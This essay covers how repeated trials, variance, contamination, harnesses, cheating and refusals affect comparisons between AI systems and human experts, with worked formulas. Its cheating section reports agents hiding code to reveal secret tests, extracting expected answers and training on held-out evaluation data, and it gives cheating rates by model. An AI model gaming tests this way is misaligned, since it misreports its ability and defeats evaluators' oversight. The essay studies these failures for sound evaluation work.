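### Wine judges who tasted the same bottle three times

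Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 glasses of wine, including sets of three from the same bottle. The judges did not know which glasses these were.

When judges scored the same wine more than once, about 10% kept their scores within a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Only about half the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine.

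These figures can be compared with chance. Suppose a judge ignores the taste and randomly gives no medal to 40% of the glasses, bronze to 30%, silver to 20% and gold to 10%. Three glasses from one bottle would all get the same result with probability 0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³, or 10%. At least one of the three would get gold and another bronze or nothing about 25% of the time. The medal shares are invented, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the judges were inconsistent, though less so than someone scoring at random.

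Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed a minimum standard based on weighted kappa, which here measures how well a judge's repeated ratings agree and treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. If an expert must reach 0.7, fewer than 30% of the judges in that competition or in a second study would qualify.

### Consistent judges who may be wrong

Wine has no answer key, so Hodgson could check whether judges repeated their scores but not whether the scores were right. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) introduced a measure for such fields, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. It rests on the idea that experts rate different cases differently and rate the same case similarly each time:

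index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is usually the variance of a judge's average scores for the different cases, multiplied by the number of times the judge scored each one. Inconsistency is the average variance among repeated scores for the same case. In an invented example, three judges each score three wines twice:

| | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
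| Judge A | 79, 81 | 87, 89 | 95, 97 | 64 |
| Judge B | 76, 84 | 84, 92 | 92, 100 | 4 |
| Judge C | 95, 97 | 87, 89 | 79, 81 | 64 |

Judge A's averages are 80, 88 and 96. Their variance is 64, and doubling it gives a discrimination of 128. Each pair of repeated scores has a variance of 2, so the index is 128/2, or 64. Judge B has the same averages, but B's repeated scores are much further apart, so the index is only 4. Dividing discrimination by the variance of repeated scores stops a judge from getting a high index by giving every wine nearly the same score.

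Judge C ranks the wines in the opposite order from Judge A and gets the same index. If one wine is better than the others, at least one of these two consistent judges is wrong. A high index is therefore compatible with expertise but doesn't prove it.

In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather-related scenarios. The three groups did not differ significantly on the study's expertise index, and pilots with more flight experience did not score higher. The study may have missed a modest difference, but people who have never flown can also rate storms as dangerous every time without knowing which ones a pilot could safely avoid.

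This limit matters even more for software. A program that rated risk by wind speed alone would give identical ratings on every repeat, so its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite, even though it ignored ice, fog and everything else a pilot has to consider. When a task has right answers, an evaluator should measure accuracy as well as consistency.

### At least one success or success every time

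When an AI agent's attempts at a task either pass or fail, evaluators can summarise repeated runs with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks in a benchmark.

pass@k is useful when somebody can recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can ask for five versions of a program and keep one that passes. Someone who uses an agent to break into a computer network also needs only one success. By contrast, an agent that refunds the wrong order has already done the damage, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for customer service and similar work.

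If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. If c runs succeeded, C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. One contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. Another 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29.

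Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7, which gives 0.34, overestimates the chance of three successes on average. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of two runs, the true probability of two successes is 25%. The observed success rate is 100% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 0% a quarter of the time, so its square averages 37.5%. The formula with C(c, k) avoids this error because it counts only actual pairs of successes.

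Systems with the same average success can differ greatly on both measures:

| Success on individual tasks | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.17 |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 40% of the time | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 70% of tasks always succeed, 30% never do | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first system can do almost any task if somebody picks out its successful attempts, but it's a poor choice for unsupervised work. Trying again doesn't improve the third system's results, but its users can learn which tasks to give it.

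Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% of them in all eight. GPT-4o must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

The chance and trivial baselines also have to use the same k. On questions with four options, guessing independently each time gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, and a pass^5 of 0.1%. A pass@5 of 80% would therefore be barely better than guessing. An agent that does nothing passes the same 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks on every attempt, so its pass^k is 38% for any k.

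### How much AI agents vary

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how this randomness affects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts.

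For each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and one changed word can lead an agent to a different approach. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

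Setting the temperature to zero for reproducibility can also lower the score. With one agent program, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, and its scores varied by about the same amount at both settings.

Other recent studies found large gaps between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer tasks. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that make changes in software products and gives no partial credit.

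| Agent or model | Test | Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | OSWorld | 10 | about 78% | about 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | *E-Bench* | 3 | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | *E-Bench* | 3 | 87.6% | 58.8% |

Rows with different numbers of attempts are not comparable, because the gap can only widen with more attempts. GPT-5.5 might look much less reliable after ten attempts than after three.

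Some of the failures came from unclear instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld tasks to state what the automatic grader would check, and GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. The agent had apparently interpreted the original instructions in different reasonable ways on different runs, and the grader accepted only some of those interpretations. A human expert might have asked what the client wanted. A fair comparison should give the expert and the agent the same instructions and the same opportunity to ask.

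### Passes that did not happen again

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues repeated tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, in their audit *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs on each of 87 tasks, with an average pass rate of 19.3%. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs, which gives a pass^5 of 13.8%.

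Performance may not be fully reliable even on the 12 tasks with five passes. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass five times in a row 59% of the time. By the same calculation as for novices who all failed, five successes rule out only a true success rate below about 55%. Showing that a system fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 successes in a row, and few benchmarks run a single task nearly that many times.

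The audit's measure of stability was hard to reproduce. Each score fell into one of three bands: pass, partial or fail. The score moved between bands on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. When Sediqin and colleagues ran a separate set of repeats on 50 of these tasks, it moved on 23 (46%). At the first rate, about 13 would have moved, and the choice of tasks can't explain so large a difference. The company that hosts a model can change the software or the load on its computers between two sets of runs, but the audit doesn't show whether this happened.

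The same researchers also examined public results on Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a text command line. These results included newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers treated the first run of each task as the recorded result and compared it with all five runs. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same system failed at least once.

On both benchmarks, when a recorded pass proved unstable, the other runs of that task tended to score lower. This is expected, because a list of successes includes both tasks the agent can do reliably and tasks it passed because one run went well. On Agents' Last Exam, recorded failures tended to score higher when repeated, which offset the lower scores and left the average over all tasks almost unchanged. A benchmark's total score can therefore be about right even if the agent cannot reliably repeat every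 success.

### Outcome consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on choosing k. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the system succeeds half the time. For the systems in the table with 70% average success, the true values are 0.16, 0.52 and 1, in the same order.

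With only a few runs, the measured value is too high. Suppose an agent's success on every task is a coin toss and the evaluator runs each task five times. There are 32 equally likely sequences of results:

- Two have five equal results and score 1.
- Ten have four equal results and score 0.36.
- Twenty have three equal results and score 0.04.

The average is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32, or 0.2, although the true value is 0. With K runs per task, an evaluator can correct for this:

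corrected consistency = (K × measured consistency − 1) / (K − 1)

For the coin-tossing agent, the corrected value is (5 × 0.2 − 1) / 4 = 0. A measured value of 0.5 becomes 0.375. The corrected value equals twice the probability that two runs of the same task have the same result, minus one, so 0.375 means that two runs agree about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, excluding 24 that had errors. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the developer allowed that setting.

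Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. The study's broader measure of reliability, which also covers robustness to rewording and whether a model's confidence is justified, improved moderately on τ-bench over two years of model development and barely at all on GAIA. The study used only two benchmarks, each with one agent program, and the same models might have been more or less consistent with a different program.

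Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. Another explanation is that the measure also rewards consistent failure. A model with a 5% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0.81, while one with a 60% chance has only 0.04. The second model is far more useful, and it is inconsistent partly because it has begun to solve tasks that the first almost always fails. An evaluator should therefore publish the success rate and pass^k next to this measure.

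### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the same numbers. If the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation s, and the gain is d, then

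runs of each system = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

This calculation uses the same significance level and power as the one for trials with people. With s at 1.5 points, the formula gives 8.8 runs per system to detect a 2-point gain and 35.3 to detect a 1-point gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. Each run covers 500 tasks, so detecting the 1-point gain takes 36 runs per system, or 36,000 attempts in total.

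A single run is especially weak evidence that a system outperforms experts when the margin is narrow. Suppose the experts score 70% and the system's true average is 69%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The system will beat the experts on about one run in four. A developer who publishes the best of several runs is even more likely to report a score above the experts', just as the best of many random guessers scores above chance.

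Individual tasks can need even more repetition than whole benchmarks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The median combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When the researchers compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably telling the agents apart would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

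Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, so the original best score overstated what the agents had achieved within the rules.

### Repeating a question and asking a new one

Running the same questions again shows how much a system's results vary on those questions, but not how it would do on others.

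| What the evaluator changes | What the results measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Variation from run to run |
| The wording, but not the meaning | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Irrelevant details, such as a date format | Sensitivity to the surroundings |
| The whole question | Performance on other questions of the same kind |

Sediqin and colleagues give figures that show how much each kind of testing contributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. With N tasks and m runs of each, the standard error of the average is

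√((0.143 + 0.040/m) / N)

Running the 87 tasks once gives a standard error of 4.6 points out of 100. Running them five times takes 435 attempts and reduces it only to 4.2 points, while running 435 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2.1 points. An evaluator who wants to know the average over all such tasks should therefore use most of the attempts on new tasks. Repeats are still necessary for measuring reliability, since one attempt per task can't show whether the system would succeed at the same task again.

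Rewording a question also tests whether performance can be reproduced. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model reword each instruction five ways without changing its meaning, then divided each tested model's accuracy on the reworded versions by its accuracy on the originals. A model that fell from 60% to 48% would score 0.8. Scores varied widely, though the newest models generally did a little better. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, so rephrasing caused more trouble than technical faults did.

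Tests that reword a question also need repeated trials. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, however it's worded. It will pass the original and fail the reworded version 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of the time. An evaluator who ran each version once might blame the new wording for these failures, even though the model would have failed just as often on a second attempt at the original.

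In the flight study, the agents worked with data from 2005 and 2006, and the main test used other flights from 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained. More runs on the 2006 flights would have made the original estimate more precise but would not have revealed this drop.

### Why experts should take the test again

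Most comparisons with experts test each person once per question, which leaves their reliability unknown. Suppose radiologists read 80% of X-rays correctly, and a model also averages 80% over five runs but reads only 60% of them correctly every time. The radiologists could be less consistent than the model. If each had an 80% chance of reading any X-ray correctly, they would get only 0.8⁵, or 33%, right all five times. If they always succeeded on the same 80% and always failed on the rest, the figure would be 80%. We can't tell these cases apart when each radiologist reads each X-ray only once.

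Each expert can read a sample of X-rays twice instead of repeating the test five times. The evaluator can then calculate the experts' pass^2 and compare it with the model's. Ten runs of the model also give its pass^2, because the formula with C(c, k) works for any k up to the number of runs. Each pair of readings has to come from the same expert, since two radiologists may disagree because they have different training, even if each is perfectly consistent.

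Retesting an expert also shows how closely a system could possibly match the expert's recorded answers. Suppose a physician gives the same yes-or-no verdict on 82% of repeated cases. If every case is equally difficult and the readings are independent, each verdict differs from the physician's usual one 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A system that always gave the physician's usual verdict would agree with the recorded answers only 90% of the time. An evaluator who didn't know this might count the other 10% as the system's errors.

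Repeated trials can also test the people who grade AI systems' work. The human graders in OpenAI's GDPval study often disagreed, perhaps because they had different professional opinions or because some of them would judge the same work differently a second time. Asking each grader to judge a few pairs again, in the opposite order, would help to distinguish these explanations.

People remember questions, however, and a physician who recognises an unusual case may repeat the earlier answer. Evaluators can hide the repeats among many other cases, as Hodgson did with the wines, wait several weeks, or change a detail that doesn't affect the diagnosis. None of this works well for the research tasks in *TasteVal*, because the experts would begin a second attempt knowing which experiments had failed. For such tasks, the evaluator can instead give each expert several similar ones, but the results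 will then vary with task difficulty as well as with the expert.

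## What changes when the subject is an AI system

Researchers developed control groups, random assignment and expert comparisons mainly to study people. These methods rely on a hundred participants being a hundred different individuals, few of whom have seen the questions before and nearly all of whom try to answer. Researchers can't safely assume any of this about an AI system. Most remedies require money or time, or make the test harder for outsiders to check.

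### A hundred runs of one model

Running a model 100 times gives a precise estimate of how that model performs with the settings used. If its scores average 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends only 0.4 points either way.

A claim about leading models in general needs a sample of models. Suppose five models from different developers score 58%, 62%, 65%, 70% and 75%. Their average is 66%, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way. That interval is probably too narrow, because developers train their models on much of the same text, so the five results aren't independent.

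People's mistakes tend to cancel out more than a model's do. If 101 people answer a question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a model has learned something false about a drug, most of its runs will repeat the error, so the majority answer will be wrong too.

The remedy is to test several models, each with more than one prompt and set of tools, and to report every combination separately. The best model in *TasteVal* cost an average of $282 per attempt. At that rate, running one combination six times on each of the eight tasks would cost about $13,500, and every further combination would add a similar amount.

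### Questions the model may have seen

Human candidates rarely see exam questions in advance, but contamination, where the test questions appear in the training data, is a normal possibility with a language model. A model can also benefit from training on questions that only resemble those in the test. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for working out an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data, without the more general ability that the test is supposed to measure. Searching the training data for exact copies of the questions would not detect this.

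Unpublished tasks such as *TasteVal*'s are the most direct protection, but other researchers can't check them for errors. A compromise is to publish some tasks and hide the rest. According to *Schema* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for tests run by the organisers and 55 private games for competitions. Hidden tasks also become less secure with use, because a company that hosts a model can see the tasks that evaluators send to the model.

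Testers can also change published questions in ways that shouldn't matter to somebody with the skill. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They gave an alphabet with some letters reordered, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the new versions about as well as the originals, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but the method can be used to test any model.

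The human group is essential because the new versions may be harder. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 78% on new versions of a test and people fall from 80% to 76%. About 4 points of the model's drop probably reflect harder questions. The other 8 points suggest that the model had memorised answers or learned a narrower skill than people have. Writing good new versions takes expert time, and each set loses its value once it has been online for a while.

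Evaluators can also use questions that did not exist when the model was trained. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model can't have read a guide to that game in training, although it may well have read about the first *Slay the Spire*. This method doesn't work if the model can search the web during the test, and it needs a continuing supply of new questions.

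### Why a human exam may not predict a model's work

An exam can be useful even if it doesn't resemble the job, because some abilities go together in people. A medical student who remembers hundreds of rare diseases has usually also spent years with patients, so the exam indirectly measures skills it doesn't test.

Suppose the correlation between exam scores and later ratings of hospital work is 0.6. A student who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam can expect a rating 1.2 standard deviations above average (0.6 × 2). That prediction comes from data on medical students. A language model can get the same exam score without any of the experience that produced the correlation, so the calculation doesn't apply to it.

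Recent results suggest that models can be strong in one ability and weak in another that usually accompanies it in people. In November 2026, METR published results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. One task was to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

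*TasteVal* found a similar mismatch within a single job. The best models it tested matched or beat the expert baseline, but models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An employer would probably assume that a person with those final scores also checked their results this way.

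The scores also depended on features of the test that real research often lacks. When the developers hid the scoring method on four *TasteVal* tasks and gave the model no feedback on its score, Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so it is unknown whether they would have done better than the model.

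A correct answer can also come from a method that won't work elsewhere. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models simple puzzles with coloured grids and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. About 70% of the models' correct answers came with the intended rule, compared with about 90% of people's.

The safest remedy is to test the AI system on the work itself, since the results of a laboratory trial can contradict those of a written test. If that costs too much, an evaluator can check across many models whether exam scores predict performance at work. This requires measuring perhaps 20 models on real work at least once, and the relationship may not hold for the next generation of models.

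### Performance and competence

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when prompted to use that knowledge (performance). For example, someone who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

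Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, perhaps because they can't control their hands well. But when psychologists showed infants objects that seemed to float, the infants stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. This test didn't require hand control, so it revealed knowledge that ordinary behaviour had hidden.

The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much more plausible that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

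Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition:

1. Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, while people notice nothing. When researchers passed the images through a model of the human retina first, the changes needed to fool the program also made the cat look more like a dog to people.
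2. Give people the machine's limits. One program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from some of the same labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
3. Give each a different but equivalent task. People recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit the programs, their accuracy collapsed too.

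Some differences remained after these adjustments. People find it trivial to judge whether two shapes are the same, but nine image-recognition networks did no better than chance, or hardly better, at this task. Those networks are many years old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

Researchers still disagree about how far to adapt a test. Hu notes that some want identical conditions for people and models, while others want conditions that suit how each processes information. But if an evaluator keeps changing the test until the model passes, and gives the experts only one attempt at the original version, the model will look better for that reason alone. The evaluator should develop the adapted test on separate practice questions and put as much effort into helping the experts as the model.

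An expert-level claim is about performance, so it doesn't require a theory of what the system knows. A company that needs reliable X-ray reports gains nothing from knowledge that the system has but doesn't use in the reports. But such knowledge matters when a small change in the set-up could bring it out, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it shows the model the current state of a game and passes on its next move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results from September 2026 for two harnesses on the semi-private games, with the total cost of each run, here to the nearest thousand dollars:

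| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
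| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and, in long conversations, replaces older material with a summary (compaction). The model scored higher with no reasoning effort on the second harness than with maximum effort on the standard one.

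OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the same two settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn.

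OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its argument is reasonable. The human players could remember why they had made their last move, and customers who use OpenAI's own products get both settings. ARC Prize also has a sound reason for using the standard harness. It gives every developer's model the same simple interface, so differences between scores come from the models and not from each company's software. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which measure different things.

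Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra is 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

Both figures depend partly on how many actions the model took, so neither is the share of games it solved. *Schema* explains that later levels count for more and that extra actions carry a quadratic penalty, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time human players who completed the level. Excluding people who never completed it helps explain why OpenAI could estimate that the average human tester scored only 48% on the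 public games.

### Equal time, money, tools or effort

A fair comparison could give people and models the same time, money or tools, or it could aim for the best possible performance from each. The choice can affect which side has the advantage.

| What the evaluator makes equal | What the comparison shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Who does better by a deadline | A model may take thousands of steps in the time a person takes for ten |
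| Money | Who does better for the same price | Prices of models change quickly |
| Tools | Who does better with the same resources | A tool that helps one side may be useless to the other |
| Best effort | What each can do under favourable conditions | Nobody knows when to stop looking for improvements |

Han and colleagues report that people playing ARC-AGI-3 had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. GPT-6 Astra's best result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, which would have paid for about 27 human attempts before bonuses. The model therefore beat people on number of actions but cost more per game.

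The price difference in *TasteVal* ran the other way, since one expert attempt cost as much as 32 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5. A company with a fixed research budget could let the model try many times and keep the attempt with the best validation score. It could also spend the money on letting a model think for longer. A version of Claude Opus 5 that did so was 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

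It can be hard to define equal tools for people and AI systems. In a third set-up, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs while it played, and it built small software libraries for some games. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the performance of the model and its tools together. Giving people a code interpreter would provide the same tool to both, but it would help only those who could program.

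Using the same prompt for every model can favor some models over others. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that prompts chosen because they worked well with one model could perform barely better than chance with another, so they used a fifth of the data to choose prompts for each model. This is a good general solution if the evaluator also fixes the amount of tuning in advance and excludes the tuning questions from the final score.

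The claim being tested should determine the test conditions. A hospital choosing a product should test it as sold, against physicians with their usual resources. A government worried about misuse should look for the best performance a determined user could get, because a weak harness could make a dangerous model look harmless. Reporting results from at least one standard set-up and one strong one makes sense, even though this roughly doubles the cost.

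### When a model cheats

Human candidates sometimes cheat too, but usually not often enough to determine the result. With recent AI agents, how testers count cheating can matter more than anything else in the test.

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the length at which the model's chance of success is 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours refer to human working time, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work for ten hours.

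In June 2026, METR applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counted the model as cheating when it exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies to get a better result. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

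| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all: those attempts were discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator discards those four attempts. Twenty hours is therefore beyond the model's horizon in the first case, within it in the second and exactly on it in the third.

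METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. The lowest depends on detecting every case of cheating, and it assumes in effect that the model would have failed those tasks without cheating. The highest gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and it is far beyond the lengths for which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, so little data constrained the curve where it mattered most. The upper end of the interval for that estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

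METR instead judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Cheating can also change how models compare. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives results from the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench benchmark. The probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek models and 78% for Grok. An evaluator who doesn't look for cheating would give Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok an advantage over Claude Opus 5.5.

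The best protection is to keep answers and grading code where the agent can't reach them. Clear instructions may also help, since METR thinks a task's wording can affect how often models cheat. Someone still has to read the transcripts, as *TasteVal*'s developers did for suspicious submissions, and long tasks produce very long transcripts. If cheating remains common, the evaluator should publish the score under each rule.

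Even without cheating, a long horizon on a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. He argues that the benchmark greatly overstates how long a research task models can complete inside those companies, and that the gap is growing. Some gap is plausible because a company's own tasks are less tidy than a benchmark's, but its size also depends on how each company defines success.

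### When a model refuses

Safety training makes models refuse some requests, particularly in biology and computer security. An expert who has agreed to take a test rarely refuses a question, so the evaluator of an AI system has to decide how to interpret refusals.

Zhang gave refusals a score of 0 when testing models alone on a long virology task. *TasteVal* treated refusals as missing data and scored Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 only on the seven tasks they did not refuse. Scoring every model and the experts on those seven tasks barely changed Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier, from 2.30 to 2.25.

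The other rule would have changed one result completely. Claude Opus 5.5's rescaled final score was 1.14, which is a geometric mean, and *TasteVal* gives 0.01 to a task on which no run beats the naive baseline. With 0.01 for the refused task, the score would have been

(1.14⁷ × 0.01)^(1/8), or about 0.63.

The same model would have gone from beating the expert baseline to trailing it by more than a third.

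Whether a refusal should score zero depends on the claim being tested. Zero is appropriate for a claim about the product, because a customer who needs the work done doesn't get it. But a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. If a safety test counts refusals as zero, evaluators could conclude that a model has little knowledge of viruses when it is only declining to answer, and someone may later find a way around the refusals.

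Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong and 75% if the evaluator ignores them. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 60% to 80%. 75% is a good estimate of that score only if the refused questions were as easy for the model as the rest, which is doubtful if it refuses mainly on advanced topics.

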